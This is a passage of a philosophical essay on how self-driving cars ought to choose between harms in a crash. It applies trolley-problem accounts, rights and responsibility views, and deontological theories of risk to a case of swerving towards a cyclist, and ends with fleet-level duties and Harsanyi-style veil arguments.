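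Someone who has created a danger is not thereby permitted to do whatever would reduce the deaths it causes. Thomson imagines a surgeon who carelessly gives five patients a chemical that destroys their organs. If they die, he will have killed them. He could save them by cutting up a healthy young man for his organs, and would then have killed one person instead of five, but he still may not do it. So a manufacturer cannot justify the swerve just by saying that its car would otherwise kill more people.

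It seems more accurate to say that the car's makers harm someone either way, at least through the car. If so, Foot's distinction does not protect the cyclist.

### Turning a danger towards someone

Thomson had a different objection to Foot's explanation. In her version of the trolley case, the driver has fainted and a passer-by can turn the trolley with a switch. He would kill one person by turning it, but would only let five die by doing nothing. Thomson thought he was permitted to turn it. If she was right, killing one person is not always worse than letting five die, so something else must explain why a surgeon may not take one patient's organs to save five others.

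Thomson started from Ronald Dworkin's idea that rights "trump" totals, so a greater total benefit is not enough to justify infringing someone's right. The passer-by can also say that the trolley was going to harm people whatever he did, and that he made it threaten fewer of them. The surgeon cannot say this, because the threat to his five patients is organ failure, and he does not transfer it to the young man. She added that the way of moving the danger must not itself infringe a right of the person it is moved to. Pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley breaks this condition, because the push would infringe the man's rights even if he landed unhurt.

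The swerve resembles the passer-by's choice because it would redirect an existing danger, in this case from the pedestrian to the cyclist. But the passer-by moves the danger from five people to one, while the car would move it from one person to another who is less likely to die. To cover the swerve, the exemption would have to be extended from numbers of people to probabilities of death.

It is also unclear whether the swerve meets the condition about rights. Thomson thought that turning the trolley would not wrong the workman on the side track if it missed him. But a car that cuts across a cyclist in her own lane arguably infringes her right of way even if it misses her. Thomson considered a similar difficulty, in which the passer-by can work the switch only by using a nail file that belongs to the workman. She wasn't sure he may use it, though others told her he clearly may. The cyclist's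 right of way matters more than the workman's right to his nail file, because it exists to prevent this kind of collision.

Thomson suspected that turning the trolley, even where permissible, wrongs the person it kills, because the passer-by decides for him that he will die to save the five. She thought this would explain why some people who approve of turning the trolley feel uneasy about it and deny that anyone has to do it. On this view, the swerve could be permissible and still wrong the cyclist.

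In 2008 Thomson decided that the passer-by may not turn the trolley after all. *Thomson's Trolley Switch* (Shaver, 2011) sets out her argument. Suppose that the passer-by could also turn the trolley onto himself. Morality does not require him to die for the five, but if he is unwilling to, he may not make someone else die for them. Suppose instead that he cannot sacrifice himself. If he would have refused to do so, he still cannot "decently regard himself as entitled" to make the workman die. If he would have agreed, the workman still has not consented. Either way, he should let the five die. Thomson did not extend this argument to the driver, who will kill somebody whatever he does. She thought that the driver must turn towards the one person, even if he would never have sacrificed himself.

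Shaver replies with the example of someone who would not accept a blackened toenail to save five lives. This reflects badly on him, but if he can save the five only by blackening somebody else's toenail, he should do it. Whether an act is right depends on the reasons for and against it, and the actor's willingness to bear the harm himself seems to be a matter of character. Shaver also notes that everyone always knew the workman had not consented, yet most people still thought turning the trolley was permissible. The toenail example is convincing about character but less so about consent, because people may reasonably demand much better grounds for taking a life without consent than for damaging a toenail. *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, a journal article on Thomson's change of mind, likewise finds her new position illuminating but mistaken.

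If the car's makers are like the driver, Thomson's later view implies that the car must swerve. If they are like the passer-by, the cyclist has a right that they not redirect the danger onto her. Kamm doubts that whether someone is driving can matter so much. On her view, it also matters how the driver comes to kill the one person. A driver who will otherwise kill five people may turn the trolley, but she thinks he may not stop it by pressing a button that topples a man onto the track, or by setting off a bomb if a fragment would kill someone nearby.

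### Using a person, and intending harm

Two further explanations depend on the victim's role in the plan. Immanuel Kant held that nobody should treat a person merely as a means. Thomson suggests that a rescuer uses someone in this way if the rescue would have failed had that person vanished just beforehand. The surgeon's plan would fail without the young man. The swerve would go better if the cyclist were not there, so the car does not use her. If the car's brakes had failed and it steered into her so that the impact would slow it down before it reached a crowd, it would be using her. A ban on using people as a means forbids that but not the swerve.

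Thomson doubted that the ban on using people as a means explains much. In her "loop" case, the side track curves back towards the five, and the trolley stops short of them only because it hits one very large man. The plan now depends on his body, just as the surgeon's plan depends on the young man's. Yet Thomson could not believe that the extra track made a major moral difference.

The doctrine of double effect separates harm that someone intends from harm that they only foresee. Foot explains that people intend their ends and the means they choose, but not the side effects. Under the doctrine, people may sometimes cause as a side effect what it would be wrong to intend. If the man on the tram track found a foothold and clung to the side of the tunnel, the driver would not get down and kill him with a crowbar. If the judge's victim proved hard to hang, the judge would have to kill him another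 way.

If the cyclist escaped, the swerve would still have done everything its designers wanted, so her death would be a side effect. The doctrine may then permit the swerve if it does enough good to justify the harm, but it does not excuse all unintended harm. In one of Foot's examples, merchants sell cooking oil they know is poisonous. They only want the money, but she says morality and law would both treat them as murderers.

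Foot came to reject the doctrine as the explanation of these cases. In an example of hers that Thomson quotes, doctors can save five patients by making a gas, but this will release lethal fumes into the room of a patient they cannot move. His death would be a side effect, like the death of the man on the tram track, yet making the gas seems wrong. Thomson argues that this is because the doctors would create a new danger. If lethal fumes were already drifting towards the five, she thought someone could permissibly deflect them towards the one. The swerving car is more like the drifting fumes, since it is already dangerous before it turns.

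Another difficulty is that intentions may not affect which acts are permissible. Kamm describes a driver who turns a trolley away from five people only because the man on the other track is his enemy. His motive is terrible, but he does what another driver could permissibly do. Similarly, suppose two companies sell identical swerving software, but one chose it because its engineers dislike cyclists. It would be odd if only the other company's cars were allowed to swerve.

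### Who is already involved?

Hübner and White propose that a car should minimise harm among the people already involved in a crash but should not endanger uninvolved people to do so. In a case from Nyholm's *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* (2018), a car carrying five people is about to hit a heavy obstacle that will kill them all, unless it swerves onto the pavement and kills a pedestrian. The expected-harm rule favours swerving, but Hübner and White would forbid it however many people were in the car.

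Hübner and White offer two definitions of an uninvolved person and do not choose between them. Under the first, which comes from Foot's distinction, someone is uninvolved if she would be unaffected by the car taking no action. The second comes from Thomson's 1976 article on the claims that people have on each other. In her example, the five people on the main track are workmen who know about the danger and receive higher wages for it. The one person on the side track is a picnicker whom the mayor invited there and promised would be safe. Thomson thought that if the mayor has to decide where the trolley goes, he should let it hit the workmen. Following this example, someone is uninvolved if she can legitimately expect to be safe where she is, has not chosen to enter traffic or gets no benefit from driverless cars.

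The pedestrian on the pavement is uninvolved under both definitions. The cyclist is uninvolved under the definition based on action, which matches how the term has been used here so far. But she is probably involved under the definition based on claims, because she is out in traffic and knows it is dangerous. If the pedestrian is involved too, the car should swerve to minimise harm between them.

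This leads to the general objection that everybody on the road takes part in traffic, benefits from it and knows its dangers. If that is enough to make them involved, the constraint protects people in cafés and on pavements but hardly anyone in the road, where most emergencies happen. Hübner and White concede much of this, observing that the pictures used in surveys about crash algorithms generally show people who are already on the road or stepping onto it, and who should arguably all count as involved.

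The best reply is that knowing about a danger is different from agreeing to everything that may happen. Thomson considered whether track workmen consent to the risk of being hit when they take the job. Nobody asks them to agree to being run down whenever this would save five people on another track, and she doubted that they consciously accept it. Similarly, the cyclist has accepted that a driver may fail to see her, but not that a car that has detected her may steer at her because somebody else stepped into the road. She also kept to the place where traffic law allows her to ride, which gives her a stronger claim than the pedestrian has, even though both use the road.

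The reply would be weaker if cars had openly followed a swerving rule for years, since cyclists would then know what to expect. But many cyclists have no other practical way to travel, so continuing to ride would not show that they agreed to the rule. The reply also shifts the emphasis from whether someone is on the road to whether she helped to cause the emergency. A later section discusses an engineering rule that protects people who did not help to cause it.

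### Responsibility for the danger

In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen makes responsibility the main consideration. In one of his cases, three friends race each other home from a party and jump over a wall in front of a truck. It is too late to brake, and the driver, Ricky, can avoid them only by steering onto a footpath where Sven is walking back to work. Under the expected-harm rule, she should steer at Sven. Kauppinen thinks this would be wrong, because the friends' recklessness created the danger and Sven should not suffer for their fun.

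Kauppinen compares this with a case in which three marathon runners jump over a barrier in front of a car. Misleading signs sent them off the route, and they reasonably believe the road is closed to traffic. They caused the danger too, but could not have known they were doing so. He thinks the driver should steer away from them, even though this risks the life of one man walking to work. Hübner and White would presumably protect the man, who has nothing to do with the emergency.

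On Kauppinen's principle, someone bears at least minimal responsibility for a dangerous situation if she acted voluntarily, was in a position to know that her action might well create it, and could have done something else without unreasonable burden. Such a person is "liable" to harm, meaning that she has lost her right against having the risk fall on her, though she does not deserve the harm. Other things being equal, anyone who can shift a risk from non-liable people to liable people should do so. Even a careful car user bears a little responsibility, since he knows that driving can endanger others. His responsibility makes no difference in the swerve case, where neither option would move the pedestrian's or cyclist's risk onto the passenger.

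The argument rests on fairness, because the friends took a gamble and lost, while Sven was merely unlucky. Kauppinen suggests that contractualists, who think principles must be justifiable to each person they affect, could accept this reasoning because the friends had a chance to avoid the danger. Rule consequentialists could accept it too, because ignoring responsibility would weaken people's incentive to be careful.

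In the swerve case, what the car should do depends on why the pedestrian stepped out. If he was looking at his phone, he is liable and the car should brake. If somebody pushed him or he was running from an attacker, he is not liable, and the car should swerve to minimise harm. His responsibility may also be small compared with what he stands to lose. A moment's inattention is much less serious than racing friends over a wall, but it could expose him to a 0.40 risk of death. Kauppinen accepts that liability comes in degrees and that an ideal distribution of risk would reflect them, but the car can only brake or swerve.

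A five-year-old who runs after a ball can hardly know that she may force a car to choose between two people, so on Kauppinen's conditions she is not responsible. The car should then swerve at the cyclist to avoid the child, although it should only brake for an adult who did the same thing. Many people would welcome the extra protection for the child, but the cyclist has done nothing different in the two cases, and her complaint is no weaker because the person who ran out was five. Responsibility also develops gradually, so a designer would have to decide whether a twelve-year-old counts as responsible.

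Kauppinen thinks current and near-future vehicles cannot judge responsibility well enough to apply his principle. Humans can often distinguish a cyclist who assumes everyone will give way from one who didn't notice a car. A vehicle would have to make such distinctions in real time. Suppose that in a thousand emergencies like the swerve case, 200 pedestrians are not responsible for stepping out and 800 are, and that the car classifies 90% of each group correctly. It would swerve 260 times, 180 times for people who were not responsible and 80 times for people who were. Nearly a third of its swerves would therefore endanger a cyclist to spare someone who, on Kauppinen's view, should have borne the risk. It would also brake rather than swerve for 20 people who had done nothing to lose their right to protection.

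He allows that driverless cars might be used before they can make these judgements, since the lives they save may justify some injustice. He suggests that human drivers might take over where collisions with other people are likely, though this would probably mean more accidents overall. Better judgement would not solve the problem in Lawlor's red-light example, described earlier. The motorcyclist who jumped the light was carrying a passenger, who may have had no say in it, and the car cannot hit one without hitting the other.

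### Whether numbers count

Some deontologists object to adding up different people's harms. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek discussed a scarce drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each. Foot thought it clear that doctors should save the five. Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance of survival. He argued that each of the six would lose only their own life, so no one would suffer a loss five times as large. Thomson thinks Taurek might also toss a coin to decide whether to turn the trolley, but she points out that his own case is about whom to save.

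A car that braked or swerved with equal probability would cause 0.355 expected deaths, compared with 0.30 if it always swerved. Choosing at random would give the pedestrian a 0.21 risk of death and the cyclist a 0.125 risk. Taurek's argument gives little support to this policy, because the conflict is mainly between two people and the pedestrian has more at stake than the cyclist. A designer can see this by comparing their risks, without adding them up.

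T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that many people's small losses cannot be added together to outweigh one person's serious harm. He imagines that equipment in a television station has fallen on a worker called Jones and is giving him very painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his. On this view, the minutes saved for ten million people could not outweigh a death, however a government valued time against lives.

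Kauppinen builds a similar limit into his rule for cases where nobody is liable. Under this rule, the driver should minimise the sum of relevant harms, and a harm is relevant only if it is serious enough compared with the competing ones. In his example, a driver must choose between a risk of permanently damaging a cyclist's arm and an equal risk of starting a rock slide that would destroy a thousand parked cars. Kauppinen thinks the driver should risk the rock slide.

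This limit does not help the cyclist in the swerve case, because everyone risks death. Comparing individual complaints may even count against her, since the pedestrian has more at stake. But Scanlon also considers whether people had a fair chance to avoid the harm. The pedestrian could perhaps have looked before stepping out, while the cyclist could have avoided the danger only by staying at home, so the cyclist's complaint may be stronger.

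The table gives the verdicts on the swerve case, assuming the probabilities are known. The next section covers whether these reasons still apply when harm is uncertain.

| Account | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Separateness of persons (Rawls, Nozick) | None on its own | No single person bears the total, but nobody compensates the pedestrian either |
| Duties not to injure (Foot) | Swerve, if the makers injure someone either way; brake, if braking only fails to save | Among injuries, choose the least; do not injure one person to help another |
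| Redirecting a danger (Thomson) | Swerving may be permissible, but nobody has to do it | The car is already a danger, but swerving may still wrong the cyclist |
| Thomson's view from 2008 | Swerve, if the makers are like a driver; brake, if they are like a bystander | A bystander may not make someone else pay for a rescue |
| Ban on using people as a means | Swerving is permissible | The plan does not need the cyclist |
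| Double effect | Swerving is permissible if the good justifies the harm | The cyclist's death would be a side effect |
| Uninvolved people, defined by action (Hübner and White) | Brake | The cyclist is safe unless the car turns towards her |
| Uninvolved people, defined by claims (Hübner and White) | Swerve, unless keeping to her lane gives the cyclist a stronger claim | Both people are taking part in traffic |
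| Responsibility for risk (Kauppinen) | Brake for a careless adult; swerve for a young child or someone who was pushed | The person who created the danger should bear it |
| Doubts about numbers (Taurek) | Unclear, perhaps a coin toss | Equal chances suit equal losses, but the pedestrian has more at stake |
| Comparing individual complaints (Scanlon) | Swerve on risk alone; perhaps brake if the pedestrian could have avoided the danger | The strongest individual complaint decides |

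## Can a duty apply when harm is only probable?

Foot's tram driver knows who will die on each track, but a car's designers have only probabilities, nearly all of them tiny. If they had a duty never to impose any risk of death, they could not let the car drive at all. If their duty covered only harm that is certain, it would forbid almost nothing the car does. It would allow even the swerve, because the cyclist has a 75% chance of surviving.

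Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that this dilemma threatens absolute constraints, which hold however much good a breach would do. He argues that it also threatens theories that give one aim lexical priority over another, so that the second aim counts only when options tie on the first. Suppose a car must first minimise the risk to life and only then consider journey time. Two routes across a city almost never carry exactly the same risk, so the car would take an hour's detour to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of a death.

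### Limits on probability

A deontologist can hold that the duty not to kill applies only when the probability of killing someone is above a certain threshold. Below that threshold, a large enough benefit can justify the risk. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler, 2007) describes similar low-probability thresholds as widespread in United States risk regulation.

The limit is hard to place. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, asks why a 0.28 probability of breaking a promise should strictly forbid an act when a 0.27 probability would leave it permissible. His answer uses stochastic dominance, the principle that nobody should choose an option if an alternative is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one.

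In his example, a man has tickets for a game but may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house that afternoon. Keeping a promise would be the best outcome and breaking one the worst. If he made no promise, he would rather see the game. Let *p* be the probability that he promised. If he goes to the game, he has a 1 − *p* chance of an outcome at least as good as seeing it without breaking a promise. If he paints, he has a *p* chance of doing at least that well, and he cannot get the worst outcome. Once *p* reaches 0.5, painting is at least as likely as the game to achieve any given level of outcome or better, so he should paint.

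This gives the threshold a rationale, but 0.5 is far too high for a car. The cyclist's risk of 0.25 falls well below it. Tarsney concedes that a judge should hardly be content with a 0.49 probability that the defendant is innocent, and he offers the principle as a minimum that deontologists may add to. An engineer who wants a limit of 1%, or one in a million, needs a different justification for it.

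### When two permissible risks exceed the limit

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised an objection that applies wherever the threshold is set. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and a car can make two useful manoeuvres, each with a 0.6% chance of killing a different pedestrian. Each manoeuvre is below the threshold, but the probability that at least one pedestrian dies if the car makes both is 1 − 0.994², or about 1.2%, which is above it. The car may therefore make either manoeuvre but not both, even though neither makes the other more dangerous.

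In Jackson and Smith's case, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can stop each skier only by shooting him. The marksman's moral theory requires him to kill deliberate attackers but forbids killing anyone who is a threat by accident, and he cannot tell which kind of threat either skier is. Suppose he may shoot only if the probability that he kills an innocent person is below some limit. If the probability that each skier is innocent is just under that limit, he should shoot each of them, but he may not shoot both, because the probability that at least one is innocent is above it.

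The defender of thresholds might say that making one manoeuvre uses up the allowance, so the car may not then make the other. Huemer replies with an example from criminal trials. Suppose that courts convict only when the probability of innocence is below one in 100,000, a thousandth of the limit. After a million convictions at that level of doubt, they should expect to have punished ten innocent people. To stay within the limit overall, they would have to demand stronger and stronger proof as the number of convictions grew. If each juror counted only the trials he had sat on, two members of the same jury might need different standards of proof. Similarly, two identical cars could wait at the same junction with the same view of the road, and only one would be allowed to turn, because the other had taken more risks that morning.

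### What each person can object to

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, try to save the threshold by basing the constraint on what each individual may object to. Each pedestrian can object only to their own 0.6% risk. Nobody faces the combined 1.2% risk, so nobody can object to it, and the car may make both manoeuvres. The same reasoning explains how a court system can be permissible even though it will almost certainly punish an innocent person. Hawley (2008), in *Moral Absolutism Defended*, also defends a version of the threshold view. In a draft, Simons (2008) similarly endorses, among other forms of deontology, one that adds up risks and benefits for a single person but not across people.

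The reply fails when both risks fall on the same person. Huemer thinks such cases are less common, but they occur often on the roads, where someone living beside a taxi depot will encounter the same fleet every day.

Huemer also describes a soldier in a just war who may not impose more than a 10% risk of death on any innocent person. He could end the war by shooting one man, who has a 10.1% probability of being a non-combatant. Or he could have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people. Either act would save many times more lives than it took. Each city-dweller faces a risk of exactly 10%, so under this limit the soldier may destroy a city but may not shoot the man.

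Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, makes the same point with the example of a driver who wants to buy running shoes. City officials tell him that his car contains a virus that will escape if he drives, travel around the world until it finds the one person who is not immune at that moment, and kill them. Each person's risk is about one in seven billion, which is presumably low enough to permit an errand, but the driver plainly may not go. Tenenbaum adds that once the virus has killed someone, that person has a complaint, and the driver knew there would be such a person.

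These cases show that a small risk to each person is not enough to make an action permissible. A limit on each person's risk could still be one of several conditions, provided it counted the risk from all of that person's encounters with the fleet.

### Counting choices

Tarsney himself replies that constraints apply to choices one at a time. Deontologists typically think that someone may not lie now even to avoid telling five equally bad lies later, so they already refuse to trade one of a person's choices against others. If the marksman should shoot each skier, he should shoot both, whatever the combined probability.

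But then it matters how many choices he makes. Suppose he can hit both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney thinks he still makes two choices, as long as he could have shot either skier alone. If he can only shoot both or neither, he makes a single choice that is over the limit, so he must let all twenty people die. Tarsney admits this is extremely counterintuitive.

He thinks that absolutists cannot avoid some drawback of this kind, and argues for this in small steps. Suppose that someone is permitted to take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others. Then a thousand people may each do this, with different potential victims. So one person may do it a thousand times in her life. If she were an alien with a thousand fingers, she could do it all at once by pressing a thousand buttons, or one master button that did the same thing. It should not matter if the master button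 were the only one, or if she knew that exactly ten innocent people would die, or knew their names. But then she is knowingly killing ten people to save ten thousand, which the absolutist forbids.

Tarsney thinks the least implausible place to stop is where the separate buttons disappear and only the master button is left. Stopping there is awkward for a software company, because releasing an update to a whole fleet is very much like pressing a master button.

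### Different kinds of act

Tenenbaum thinks moral rules apply to kinds of act, and he rejects the assumption that a deontological theory should incorporate probability by multiplication. Killing someone, endangering them and exposing them to a trivial risk are different kinds of act, and people need much better reasons for endangering someone than for imposing a trivial risk. The boundaries between these kinds are vague, so there is no exact probability at which an act becomes wrong. If a shot at an attacker would seriously endanger a bystander, aiming a millimetre to one side does not make it permissible.

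Probability alone also doesn't determine what kind of act someone performs. A mediocre driver who is a very bad shot might be more likely to kill a man by driving him home than by firing at him from ten metres, but only the shooting counts as endangering him. This could explain why steering a car towards a cyclist seems worse than overtaking her many times, even if the total risk is the same.

In another of Tenenbaum's examples, a truck driver is taking food to a town with a famine. The quickest way is across farmland where children often run, and he sits too high to see them. Tenenbaum thinks the driver is not permitted to cross, even if the food might otherwise arrive too late. During the harvest, a strictly enforced rule keeps the children away. The driver still cannot be certain that the fields are empty, but Tenenbaum thinks he must then cross them.

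Tenenbaum accepts that several permissible acts can make up an impermissible whole, which Jackson and Smith treat as absurd. *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks* also examines how it can be permissible to take each of several risks but not all of them together. Tenenbaum imagines an employee who brings his dog to work although one colleague, he does not know which, is seriously allergic to it. The dog could harm her only if a lift broke down with all three of them inside. If that happened on one of his occasional trips, he could call it a tragic coincidence. But suppose he becomes the lift operator and spends all day in the lift with the dog. Each trip is as safe as before, but he has adopted a policy that is likely to hurt her eventually, so he can no longer call the harm a coincidence.

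The example is persuasive about the excuse, but less persuasive about the claim that the single trips were permissible and only the policy was wrong. A consequentialist can reply that if the dog's company isn't worth the risk over thousands of trips, it isn't worth the risk on one, although the mistake on one trip is too small for anyone to notice. Engineers can use Tenenbaum's account to judge a design, but it doesn't give them a number that a car could use to compare its options, which it has to do many times a second.

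### Weighing a possible breach

Huemer himself suggests giving up absolute constraints. If an act that certainly breaches a duty has weight *W* against it, an act with probability *p* of breaching the duty has weight *pW* against it. In the swerve case, suppose that killing an uninvolved person counts as much as *k* other deaths. Braking still scores 0.41 and swerving scores 0.05 + 0.25*k*, so the car should brake if *k* is above 1.44.

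Jackson and Smith's objection does not apply to this method. Two manoeuvres that each carry a 0.6% risk have twice the expected breaches of one and, other things being equal, twice the benefit, so if one is worth making, both are. But the constraint no longer holds when enough people are in danger. If *k* is 3 and every pedestrian in the road faces the same risks as the one in the original case, the car should brake when there are one or two pedestrians and steer at the cyclist when there are three.

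The philosopher Seth Lazar takes a broadly similar approach. Tarsney thinks it gives up most of what is distinctive about deontology. That seems too strong, since the approach can still take into account who does the harm and to whom. Lazar notes in *Duty and Doubt* that deontologists do not let people simply minimise the total number of breaches of a duty, because each person must attend to their own wrongdoing first. A company that accepted this could not steer its car at a cyclist to stop two rival companies' cars from hitting people.

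Tenenbaum's objection is harder to answer. If lying is wrong because it is disrespectful, an act with a 10% chance of being a lie need not be a tenth as disrespectful as a definite lie. A deontologist may therefore be unable to say what the product *pW* measures, despite its apparent precision. In practice, *k* is also as hard to justify as a threshold, though a small error in *k* changes the verdict only in close cases.

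Some philosophers try to keep an absolute priority for life within expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice that multiplies values by probabilities. Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach argue in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* that this can answer the critics. One way is to cap the total value of small benefits. If all the time that travellers could ever save were worth at most half a death, no amount of it would justify killing someone for certain, but a time saving worth a thousandth of a death would justify a one in 10,000 risk of doing so. The drawback is that each minute is worth less as the total grows, so whether one car may hurry depends on how much time other cars have already saved, a problem much like the one with the jurors.

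The question is far from settled. Barrington's *Deontological Decision Theory* (2022) discusses existing absolutist theories of risk and proposes another, called filtered maximization. Black's *Absolute Prohibitions Under Risk* (2020) also addresses the problem, and *Absolutism and its Limits* (Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn, 2024) considers how to compare a risk to one life with minor ailments and inconveniences.

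### Rights against risk, and duties to take care

The discussion so far has treated killing someone as the wrong, and risk as mattering only because it might lead to a death. But when the car swerves, it misses the cyclist three times in four, and it is natural to think she still has a complaint when it does.

In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), Thomson doubted that people have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them. David McCarthy defended such a right in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997). In *Imposing Risk* (2017), John Oberdiek argues that a risk diminishes a person's autonomy by taking away options that would otherwise have been safe, even if it never leads to injury and she never finds out about it. On this account, a fleet that will swerve into cycle lanes diminishes the autonomy of everyone who uses them, because riding there is no longer the safe option it was.

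A right against every risk would bring back the original problem, since all driving would infringe it. Its defenders must say either that good enough reasons can override the right or that it covers only unjustified risks. Either way, they need an account of which risks are justified. The right is therefore more useful for explaining why a near miss matters than for deciding what a car should do.

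A duty to take care avoids part of the problem because it concerns conduct, not results. A driver either checks her mirror or doesn't, whether or not a crash follows. Tenenbaum derives a duty to find things out from ordinary moral rules. A host who must not serve meat to vegetarians has to ask whether her guest is one. Knowing that he has always lived in Texas, and so probably isn't vegetarian, is not enough, but she can stop asking once he has told her. Similarly, a car approaching a van that hides a crossing should slow down until its sensors can detect what is behind the van, instead of relying on the crossing usually being empty.

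How much checking is enough depends on what could go wrong. In one of Tenenbaum's examples, a man lets children pet his placid llama. A girl's parents say she hates being spat on, and he can honestly tell them that his llama does not spit. Then he learns that she is so allergic to llama saliva that contact would leave her in agony for life. His evidence about the llama has not changed, but Tenenbaum thinks he may no longer count as knowing that it will not spit. Similarly, a self-driving car could treat an object as a plastic bag if a mistake would only mean a bump, but need better evidence if the object might be a child.

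However, duties of this kind give little guidance in the swerve case, where the car has no time to find anything out. They apply mostly to what the car did earlier, such as how fast it was going. Checking also takes time, and someone has to decide how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth. A duty of care therefore still requires weighing probabilities, but much of the weighing moves to the design stage, when engineers can compare precautions.

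### A billion manoeuvres

Suppose that a turn across traffic has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone, and that a company's 500,000 cars make this turn a billion times a year, with a new software version replacing the old one every two months. The expected number of deaths is 100 a year, and the probability that nobody dies is effectively zero. Whether the turn is within a 1% limit on the probability of a death depends on whether the duty applies to each turn, each car, each software version or the whole fleet.

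| What the duty attaches to | Turns counted in a year | Expected deaths | Within a 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One manoeuvre | 1 | 0.0000001 | Yes |
| One vehicle | 2,000 | 0.0002 | Yes |
| One software version | About 167 million | About 17 | No |
| The company | 1 billion | 100 | No |

The duty cannot apply to each manoeuvre separately, because the engineers know how often the cars will turn. If it did, the limit would never apply and the 100 deaths would not count as an objection. The engineers cannot defend their policy by describing one manoeuvre, just as the lift operator cannot defend his by describing one trip.

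A single vehicle would need fifty years to reach a 1% chance of killing someone. The company might argue that this per-vehicle risk is the fair comparison, because 500,000 human drivers who turned as often and as safely would also kill 100 people a year, and nobody would say that each driver breached a duty by turning. But the company chooses how all 500,000 cars turn, while a human driver chooses only for one. The company can also use what it learns from one death to change how every car behaves.

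Attaching the duty to the software version fits the decision people at the company actually make, which is whether to release it. But the fleet reaches a 1% chance of a death after about 100,000 turns, which takes less than an hour. A limit on each version would therefore forbid the turn, but the company could comply by releasing a trivial update every fifty minutes, and 100 people would still die. Tarsney's way of counting choices gives an equally odd result. If one switch controlled the turn for the whole fleet, it would exceed the limit, but if the company had a separate switch for each of 20,000 equally busy junctions, each switch would carry a yearly risk of about 0.5% and stay within the limit.

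If the company owes the duty, nobody can escape the limit by relabelling software. But 10,000 small companies making 100,000 turns each would all be just within the limit, and together they would kill as many people as the large company. The most reasonable conclusion is that the company does owe the duty, but that a limit on its total probability of killing anyone is the wrong way to express it.

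A limit on the risk to each person works better, though it is not sufficient. If the 100 deaths were spread evenly over 10 million residents, each resident's yearly risk would be one in 100,000. If they were all among 5,000 cyclists who use the affected junctions, each cyclist's risk would be 2%, which the limit would forbid.

The company also has to consider whether it could make the turn safer. Suppose that waiting for a larger gap would add four seconds and halve the risk. At the US government's 2015 values for time and life, the wait costs about 1.5 cents per turn and the reduction in risk is worth 47 cents. For the whole fleet, the wait costs about $15 million a year and prevents 50 deaths, a benefit worth $470 million at the same values. The ratio is the same for one turn as for a billion, so however the turns are grouped, a company that refused to wait would be failing to take reasonable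 care.

If halving the risk took ten minutes instead, the delay would cost about $2.22 per turn, which is too much to be justified by the same calculation. Many people would accept a 1 in 20 million risk to themselves to save ten minutes, but here the person who saves the time is often not the one who bears the risk. Across the fleet, having each passenger wait ten minutes would save 50 lives a year.

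## Does writing the rule in advance remove the conflict?

In the swerve case, the cyclist can object that the car endangers her to protect somebody else. But programmers write the rule long before any particular emergency, when nobody knows who will be cycling past and who will step into the road. If the rule lowers everyone's risk as judged at that time, everyone has a self-interested reason to accept it, and it is less clear what the cyclist can object to later.

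### Not knowing who you will be

The economist John Harsanyi developed this kind of argument in 1953, though he was interested in how a society should share out goods. He imagined someone choosing a distribution for a community of *N* people, with the same 1/*N* chance of ending up in each position. If she is rational and selfish, she will choose the distribution that gives her the highest expected utility, which is

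Σᵢ (1/N × Uᵢ) = (Σᵢ Uᵢ) / N

where Uᵢ is the utility of position *i*. The right-hand side is the community's average utility. So a selfish person who does not know who she will be chooses the same distribution as a utilitarian who cares about everybody equally. If the positions carry risks of death instead of goods, she chooses the policy with the fewest expected deaths.

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller made a similar argument about automated cars in 2017, which Hübner and White describe and criticise. Gogoll and Müller first consider letting each owner choose how their car behaves in a crash. In their simplified version, an owner can have the car protect its occupants above all else or minimise harm to everyone. Whatever other people choose, each owner is safer with the first setting, so selfish owners pick it. Owners who would accept some risk for the common good, but not if others exploit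 them, eventually do the same. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the choice that is best for each owner individually leaves everyone worse off than if all the cars had minimised harm.

Gogoll and Müller conclude that every car should have the same mandatory setting, which should minimise harm. They reason, much as Harsanyi did, that people cannot know what position they will occupy in a future crash and so should assume an equal chance of each. On that assumption, minimising harm gives them the best chance of escaping injury. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both mandatory and personal settings. However, Hübner and White observe that a car in an unavoidable crash will do something whether or not its programmers planned for it.

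Harsanyi argues that people should choose as if they did not know their position, so that they cannot favour themselves. Gogoll and Müller instead treat this ignorance as a fact about road users. Their argument therefore needs no moral theory, but it fails wherever people know something about the position they are likely to occupy.

### Who has an equal chance?

If everyone in the software update case shared all the road roles equally, the update would lower each person's yearly risk of death from about 6.3 to 4.7 in a million, so nobody would have a selfish reason to object.

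If each person always travels the same way, the update lowers a car occupant's risk from 6 in a million to 2 and a pedestrian's from 5 to 3.75, but raises a cyclist's from 20 to 40. Most people change roles to some extent. For someone who divides her travel between cars and a bicycle, the update reduces her risk only if she cycles for less than a sixth of the time. If she cycles for a fifth of the time, her risk rises from 8.8 in a million to 9.6. Someone who only walks and cycles is safer under the update only if she cycles for less than about a seventeenth of the time.

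People know roughly how much they cycle. A regular cyclist who considers only her own interests will therefore reject the update, and Gogoll and Müller cannot persuade her without asking her to ignore what she knows. Harsanyi can ask this of her because he thinks fairness requires it. But that is a moral claim about impartiality, which she can dispute, and he can no longer say that the update is in her interests.

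### Protecting whoever would be worst off

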